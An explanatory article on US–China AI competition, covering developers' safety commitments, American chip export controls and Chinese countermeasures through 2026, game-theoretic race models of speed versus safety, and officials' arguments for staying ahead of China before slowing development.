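# US–China Technology Rivalry and AI Safety Commitments

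## The companies, their safety commitments and the trade restrictions

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They compete for customers, researchers and compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models). Since 2019 the US government has restricted the technology Chinese companies are allowed to obtain, and the Chinese government has responded with its own restrictions.

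Many AI developers have made safety commitments, which are public promises to test, limit, delay or withhold AI systems, or to refuse certain uses of them. Companies and governments in both countries cite the rivalry when they adopt, weaken or refuse such commitments. The usual argument is that delaying a model gives up some of the lead, which in this debate means the time by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. The US government also gives protecting that lead as a purpose of its trade restrictions.

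### The competitors

A developer that sells a closed model keeps the trained parameters, or weights, on its own servers, and customers use the model through an app or a paid API. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes an open-weight model lets anyone download, run and modify the weights. It cannot recall the copies, so it has to decide before release whether to withhold the model.

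| Company | Main business | How it releases models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | ChatGPT and the GPT models | Mainly closed, with some open-weight models |
| Anthropic (US) | The Claude models | Closed |
| Google (US) | Search, cloud services, the Gemini models | Gemini closed; the smaller Gemma models open-weight |
| Meta (US) | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Known for its open-weight Llama models; now also closed ones |
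| xAI (US) | Elon Musk's AI company, maker of Grok | Closed; has published some older versions |
| Nvidia (US) | Designs most of the chips used to train AI | Open-weight models, as a sideline to chips |
| Alibaba (China) | Online retail, cloud services, the Qwen models | Mostly open-weight; some of the largest closed |
| DeepSeek (China) | AI laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund | Open-weight |
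| Moonshot (China) | Start-up, maker of the Kimi models | Mostly open-weight |
| Z.ai (China) | Start-up, formerly Zhipu, maker of the GLM models | Mostly open-weight |
| Tencent (China) | WeChat, games, the Hunyuan models | Both |
| ByteDance (China) | TikTok, the Doubao assistant | Mainly closed, with some open-weight models |
| Huawei (China) | Telecoms equipment, phones, Ascend AI chips | Some open-weight models |

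Nvidia and Huawei matter mostly as suppliers. Nvidia wants to sell to both countries, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative, so Huawei gains customers at home whenever either government keeps Nvidia out of China.

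### Three kinds of commitment

Safety commitments differ chiefly in who can release the company from them. A safety framework is a developer's written policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic published an influential early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original version defined a series of ascending safety levels. If tests showed that a model could, for example, give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put the matching security and misuse protections in place before it went further. A company can change its own framework, and some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard because of what rivals do.

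A company can refuse a use or a customer on ethical grounds, however safe the system may be. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded with principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, in a post that referred to global competition for AI leadership.

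California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, makes companies' voluntary safety promises partly enforceable by imposing legal duties they cannot drop on their own. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines for breaches. The Act does not set how strict a framework must be, and each company still chooses most of what its framework contains. Once a company publishes its framework, it must follow it and publicly explain any material changes.

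### How a chip export control works

Export controls are rules requiring a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces most US export controls.

The Bureau's controls on AI chips start from a threshold for total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since 2023 the strictest category has covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they have enough performance per square millimetre, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small, dense chips to match a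 large one.

Exporters need a licence to send a chip above the threshold to certain destinations. The Bureau reviews each application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. A presumption of denial comes close to a ban. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold.

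The rules depend on where the buyer is based as well as where the chips are delivered. The strictest apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the Bureau's list of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever it is, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Being made in Taiwan does not exempt a chip, because the foreign direct product rules apply American controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts.

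The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of named foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, a requirement that normally extends far beyond advanced chips. The department is likely to deny such licences, according to a Reuters report that The Business Times carried as *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Reuters also reported that Washington had held off adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

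These rules covered the sale of hardware and for years left renting largely unrestricted. A Chinese developer that could not buy H100s could pay to use them over the internet in a Malaysian data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers from local data centres and probably also because chips were being diverted.

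Developers can also make up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers, often including the intermediate reasoning. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities with much less compute than it took to develop them. Developers routinely distill their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute between American and Chinese companies is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service. The chip rules do not cover this practice, since the developer needs only accounts with the company whose model it wants to copy.

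### The restrictions from 2019 to 2026

Washington's first restrictions responded to the conduct of specific companies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, citing alleged violations of American sanctions on Iran. The following year it extended the controls on Huawei to chips that foreign factories make with American tools, which cut the company off from its main chip manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. In October 2019 the department listed 28 Chinese organisations over the surveillance and detention of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, including the face-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The October listings responded to how companies used AI, whereas most later measures have aimed to limit how much AI capability China can acquire.

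The rules of 7 October 2022 changed US policy by restricting access for China as a whole to advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) reproduces the explanation given by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". From then on, a large lead was an aim of government policy as well as a commercial concern.

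The 2022 rule restricted chips that had both high processing performance and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept much of the processing power. The Bureau closed that gap on 17 October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the Bureau replaced the connection-speed test with a performance-density test, widened the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale through third parties, and added 13 organisations to the Entity List. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, cited Chinese military modernisation as the reason. The new rule also covered chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and the meaning of that phrase became important three years later.

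On 2 December 2024 the Bureau listed another 140 organisations, most of them Chinese and many of them involved in chip production, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. It added Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025. In March it listed about 80 more organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and six subsidiaries of the server and cloud company Inspur. A review committee judged that the academy had developed large models for military purposes. The academy told reporters that it was a private non-profit research institution and that the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

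In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide for advanced chips and, for the first time, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), eighteen allies could receive chips without individual licences, many other countries had a presumption of approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive destinations faced a presumption of denial. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did. The administration kept the earlier controls on China and, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American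 regulations. It also warned data centres about training models for Chinese companies, but only where the work might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

Policy on sales to China then changed direction several times within a year. Nvidia had designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to fit under the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it reversed that decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In November the White House told other agencies that it would not allow sales of the B30A, a scaled-down version of a newer Nvidia chip, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). In December President Trump said that he would permit sales of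 the H200, which has the same processing power as an H100 and more memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the H200 decision into law on 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions that include a cap on volume of 50 percent of American sales (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The H200's TPP is more than six times that of the H20, which the US government had blocked nine months earlier. The Bureau justified the change by the need to secure American leadership in AI. Sullivan had justified the original restriction in almost the same terms, so the goal of keeping the American lead does not by itself settle whether the government should allow more chip sales or fewer.

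On 16 November 2026 the Bureau issued a 132-page interim final rule on renting chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Interim final status lets the department bypass much of the normal rulemaking process, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the central requirement is that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips involved, and separate sites count together if they operate as one pool. At 15,800 TPP for each H100, the threshold is roughly 750 chips, as The Vanguard USA (2026) reported, citing TechCrunch.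 The Diffusion Rule, by comparison, would have let a supplier ship 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence to a single customer outside the embargoed countries.

The rule also covers data-centre operators, including those that had no part in importing the chips. A centre that already provides this much compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect. Suppliers must check who owns or controls the centre's customers, and if the centre will not provide this information, they must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it. The Bureau exempted computing for commercial recommender systems, which rank products and posts for shoppers and social-media users, provided the arrangement is reported.

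Separately, the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because the department sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth country, with an exception for preapproved entities, while other summaries name only the five. Shipping advanced chips to most of the Middle East already required a licence, which may explain the difference. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) described the rule as taking effect immediately. By its own terms, it took effect on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and both Holland & Knight and Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn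 neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, give that date as 19 November 2026. The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its powers to cloud computing, but the Senate has not passed it, though the House of Representatives has. WilmerHale therefore questions whether the Bureau has the authority to regulate the provision of computing capacity at all. The Bureau now maintains that the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered some rentals, such as when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has told companies in breach to report themselves. Nvidia had used a similar limit, refusing to sell to customers that rented more than 50 percent of their processors to Chinese companies.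 Singh reports that since the rule, chip sellers have told some smaller cloud providers to drop all Chinese customers, which goes further than the rule requires.

A week later, on 23 November, the department used the Entity List for the first time since October 2025. It listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six companies linked to it, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and others about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in South-east Asia, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says that it complies with American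 export controls. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the Megaspeed listing lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the Bureau rejects his reading and considers any unlicensed sale of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed unlawful, wherever the chips are made.

### China's countermeasures

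Beijing has used two main tools, its demand for chips and its supply of minerals. When Washington let the H20 back into China in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and urged companies to avoid it. By November, according to Reuters' sources, new data centres with any state funding could use only domestic chips, and projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Nvidia said it had no share left of the Chinese market for data-centre computing. The policy protects Chinese chip makers such as Huawei, and it means American companies may be unable to sell chips in China even when Washington permits it.

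China has leverage over the supply of hardware because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chip-making equipment. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it announced much wider controls, which called for case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips. They also covered foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, an extension that closely resembles the American foreign direct product rules. President Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff. China's Commerce Ministry called its measures defensive and said export controls were not a ban and it would approve applications that met the requirements, according to a Bloomberg report that the Ukrainian outlet Головне в Україні carried as *Китай закликає США відмовитися від тарифних погроз і повернутися до переговорів*.

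After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, Beijing suspended its new rare-earth controls for a year. In exchange, Washington suspended a rule extending the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the US suspension to end on 9 November 2026. According to PolicyRisk, an automated digest of federal notices, the Bureau has since extended it to 10 January 2027.

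The November 2026 rule strained this arrangement. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry said that the United States had abused export controls and departed from the two leaders' consensus, and it promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Xi was to host Trump at a summit in Shenzhen days later, and officials expected to hold their first dialogue on AI safety around the summit. The 2025 tariff truce was due to expire about two months after the ministry's statement.

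## How hostility between rivals changes the choice between speed and caution

The American trade restrictions may lengthen the American lead, which gives the leading companies more time to be careful about safety, but they may also make the two countries more hostile to each other, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. Modellers can compare these effects using race models, which are simplified games where each competitor decides how much speed to give up for safety. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice.

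Competition tends to erode caution because a developer that takes a precaution, such as delaying a model for testing, reduces its own chance of winning, while its rivals also benefit if the precaution prevents a disaster. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that when developers hurry, AI systems at each level of capability have less time to contribute to that research before the next level arrives.

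### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety slows it by one unit. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, which ends the race. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

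Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team considers a rival's win. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

### When two teams know each other's capabilities

Suppose there are two teams and the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can without tempting the laggard to cut corners and overtake it. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard has to go just below s − Δ to win. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

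s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader can sustain at most s = min(1, Δ/e), which matches the paper's result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a limiting case of a more general model.

With a lead of Δ = 0.3 and enmity of e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. Suppose the leader's government then restricts exports to the laggard, and the lead grows to 0.5. If enmity stayed at 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety. If the restriction also raised enmity to 1, safety would fall to 0.5 and the chance of disaster would rise to 50 percent, even though the lead had grown by two thirds. At that level of enmity, the lead would have to exceed 0.6, twice its original size, to make the race safer than it was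 at the start. In general, as long as safety is below 1, a restriction reduces the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

The paper gives every team the same enmity, but its derivation uses only the trailing team's, because the leader wants to win whatever it thinks of its rival. So if the United States is ahead, American hostility towards China affects safety in this version of the model only by changing how bad Chinese decision-makers expect an American victory to be.

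High enmity can make large risks look acceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the formula, to bring the risk below 10 percent, a leader needs a lead of more than 0.9 if the laggard's enmity is 1, but only more than 0.18 if it is 0.2.

### When teams do not know their capabilities

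Suppose that n teams are racing and each knows only that every team's capability, including its own, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The rise is smaller when μ is large, because capabilities are then further apart and a small change rarely decides the race. Each extra win replaces a rival's win worth (1 − e)s with the team's own win worth s, a gain of es. The expected gain is therefore εes/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its AI less safe by ε, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when es/μ = 1/n, so

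s = min(1, μ/(ne)).

This again agrees with the paper. Doubling the number of teams has the same effect as doubling enmity (e). With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, while four teams choose a safety level of 0.5. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, presents a more recent model in which splitting an industry among more developers likewise shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

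### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams in two situations.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 and μ = 2 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 67% |

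A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if that capability is low. When capabilities vary widely, a reckless winner is therefore unlikely, because every team would have to be weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts precautions whenever the second team is close behind, which can happen even if both teams are strong. The paper notes an exception, shown in the second column, that public information is safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

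The safest case, in which teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own, is hard to apply to companies that constantly test their own models. That leaves private and public information, and which is riskier depends on how much luck is involved. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker side win sometimes, and use "decisiveness" to mean how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. They find that public information is riskier than private only when decisiveness is high. If luck matters a great deal, cutting corners gains a team little, and two rivals who know they are closely matched both become more careful.

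The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example shows how the mechanism could work, but it does not test the model.

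### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, identifies conditions in which a longer lead makes a race more dangerous, which never happens in the formula of Armstrong and colleagues. In the 2022 model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over many periods. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A laggard that deploys early has some chance of winning outright, whereas in the earlier model it has none if the leader keeps enough of a margin.

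In the paper's model, the laggard waits when enmity is moderate or it has little chance of success, and the risk rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on technology that it does not yet understand. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the former laggard can get the same performance more safely. A restriction that leaves a rival behind but still capable, and more hostile, could therefore be worse than no restriction, while one that leaves it with no realistic chance could make the race safer. Greater enmity never lowers the risk in the model. The paper warns against using these results to justify manipulating the gap between rivals and suggests that reducing enmity may work better.

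Experiments with human players give some support to the idea that falling behind makes a competitor more dangerous. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of one game, by Domingos and Han. In each round, a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which it has a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The company further ahead wins a prize of 100, but every unsafe choice adds to a risk that the company itself bears. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants reacted to their opponents' earlier choices. Players in a laboratory risk much less than governments do, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

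A leader can also try to trade for the laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between the two rivals.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

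Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, but developers release models repeatedly and can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The hazard is roughly the rate at which racing brings on a disaster. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

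Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. The parameter β, which measures the harm a firm suffers from its rival's progress, resembles enmity. But when the hazard is constant, a higher β lowers the first cutoff and makes pacing easier to sustain, because evenly matched firms gain less from growing together. Firms harmed by each other's progress can therefore still pace themselves when each can see and respond to what the other does.

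That result depends on each side seeing what the other does. If firms keep new models hidden until release, one of them can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten it. Learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners in the single-round model, but in a continuing race it also lets each side check that the other is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms, though they think the results may apply to the United States and China.

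Some safety precautions cause little delay or even protect a developer's lead. Good security around a model's weights makes misuse less likely and stops rivals from copying them. Developers have reason to take such precautions at any level of enmity, so the formulas apply only to precautions that cause delay. Safer technology can also encourage riskier choices. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they can settle on waiting until they have mastered the technology. Reducing the risk of that version from 21 to 16 percent can therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

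A developer that comes second can also cause a disaster, because it still releases its models. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides take fewer precautions when the loser's choices also affect the risk, since each side then controls less of the outcome.

Armstrong and colleagues always value a disaster at 0, so their model cannot vary how bad a disaster would be separately from enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, separates the two. In its model, two states either race, with an assumed 15 percent chance of disaster, or pause. The cost of disaster, C, can exceed the value of a safe win, which is 1. The winner's advantage, W, has the same role as enmity.

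Example values show how much hostility matters. If the states are equally capable, W is 1 and uncertainty about the technology is low (σ = 0.1), each state prefers to pause when the other does once C exceeds about 1.6. It would pause alone only if C exceeded about 8.9. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. A longer lead widens the gap between the two states' thresholds. With W back at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader will join a mutual pause once C exceeds 0.4, but the laggard only once it exceeds 2.8.

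*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes, more bleakly, that rivals drive safety down to the minimum. It scores each side by its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The score leaves out disaster, so in this model a pause can never benefit either side, and the conclusion follows largely from the choice of score.

Treating each country as one player hides differences and competition within it. A government may care most about military power and a company about customers, and neither is a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that American leaders face an election every four years, which can favour short-term decisions over the national interest. In the public-information formula, Δ is the gap between the leader and the second-ranked team, wherever that team is based. If the runner-up is another American company, slowing Chinese developers does not widen that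 gap, so it does not allow the leader to be more cautious.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a repeated race in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. Against a careful rival, an unsafe team that is twice as fast gets two thirds of the market instead of half. Ignoring the cost of precautions and the final prize, it loses that advantage once its chance of being found out passes one quarter. Reputation can therefore reward caution if customers or regulators can detect carelessness. This is part of the reasoning behind the "race to the top" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes to encourage.

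### What Δ and e would measure

Complete safety lowers a developer's score by one unit, so Δ measures the lead relative to the delay that complete precautions would cause. If a developer is six months ahead and complete precautions would delay its next model by a year, Δ is 0.5. If more dangerous models need two years of precautions, the same lead gives a Δ of only 0.25. Estimating Δ therefore requires estimates of both the lead and the delay. Release dates are an imperfect guide to the lead because they already include the delays that each developer has accepted. The gap in compute, researchers and money is closer to capability in the model's sense.

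Enmity is how much a competitor loses when its rival wins safely, as a share of what it would lose in a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute it to existing hostility and the size of the advantage the technology gives the winner. They expect enmity to be fairly low over a technology of modest importance, such as a next-generation fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because losing that race does little harm. Useful indicators of enmity over AI would include how quickly an AI lead could become a military advantage and whether the loser would still have access to the winner's technology. Public statements are weaker evidence, because officials and companies may exaggerate a threat to win support or funding.

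Both quantities affect decisions through people's beliefs about them. Han, who models technology races, argues that believing there is an AI race can lead developers to cut corners on safety, whether or not the race is real.

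## The view that staying ahead of China comes before slowing down

Senior American officials argue that the United States should protect its lead in AI before it considers slowing development. In the race models, their view corresponds to an enmity close to 1, because they consider a Chinese victory about as bad as a disaster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, at an event held by the news site Breitbart, that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He indicated that even the large American defence budget would not protect the country if China won.

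### The case in its supporters' words

Supporters of this view argue that whoever leads in AI gains lasting military and economic power. They say American safety rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, which would use the time to catch up or move ahead, and that this would shift power to Beijing.

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) made much of this view official policy. Its premise is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The Plan concludes that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and directs federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. It also supports safety work that does not hold companies back, including monitoring for unforeseen risks, research into how models work, and government testing of frontier models for threats to national security.

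Industry leaders challenged this view in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. President Trump responded the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. That requires a point at which the race is won, because otherwise there is always a reason to put off caution.

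House Speaker Mike Johnson made the most specific argument against a mandatory slowdown. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN the same day, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He wanted some safety measures and proposed that Congress and the companies meet to work them out. He also said that if the companies wanted to slow down voluntarily, "that's fine".

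This last concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If Chinese companies would overtake American ones during a moratorium, they could also do so during a voluntary slowdown of the same length. Johnson therefore seems to object at least partly to compulsion itself, whatever China does.

The administration has kept the same position while talking to Beijing. In November Bessent described a dialogue in which the two governments would share practices for testing models and communicate about serious incidents. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

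### The companies' version, and whether they can be trusted with it

OpenAI had made the argument a year and a half earlier, in March 2025, when its vice president for global affairs sent the White House proposals for the Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). Two months before that, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Lehane wrote that R1 was at best as good as several American models, but that it showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

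He listed American state laws among China's strategic advantages because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is plausible for open-weight models, whose developers may have no presence in the state. He asked the federal government to relieve companies of the 781 AI bills state legislators had already introduced that year. In exchange, companies could voluntarily share information about risks with the government and let it test their models. Participating companies would be protected from liability, including under state safety rules for frontier models. He acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

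Google asked for much the same thing. Its submission called for policies to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", TechTarget reported. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

Critics reply that the companies have a commercial interest in this argument. Fortune (2025) remarked on how often OpenAI's proposals invoked China, and Lehane did so on subjects that have little to do with safety. For example, he argued that American companies must remain free to train on copyrighted material because Chinese developers were unlikely to respect copyright and already had access to the same data. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). "It's their fault that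 we have the race condition in the first place," he said.

A company can profit from an argument that is nevertheless correct, so the charge is mainly a reason to ask for independent evidence. Supporters of the view also reply that companies may have selfish reasons for wanting rules. Bessent told a House committee that the large laboratories must not achieve "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to suit the companies they are meant to restrain, because this would stop innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He favoured wider use of open models instead. David Sacks, a White House adviser who co-signed the Action Plan, told the companies to stop claiming that their interest in slowing down was entirely selfless, and noted that they could be legally liable if their products caused a serious cyberattack, according to the Greek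 news site Reporter.

Sacks also told the chief executives that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. That is harder than he implied, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm cannot end a race by slowing down alone, and an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law. Amodei and other executives have asked the government for an antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate on safety.

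### The argument in the fight over state laws

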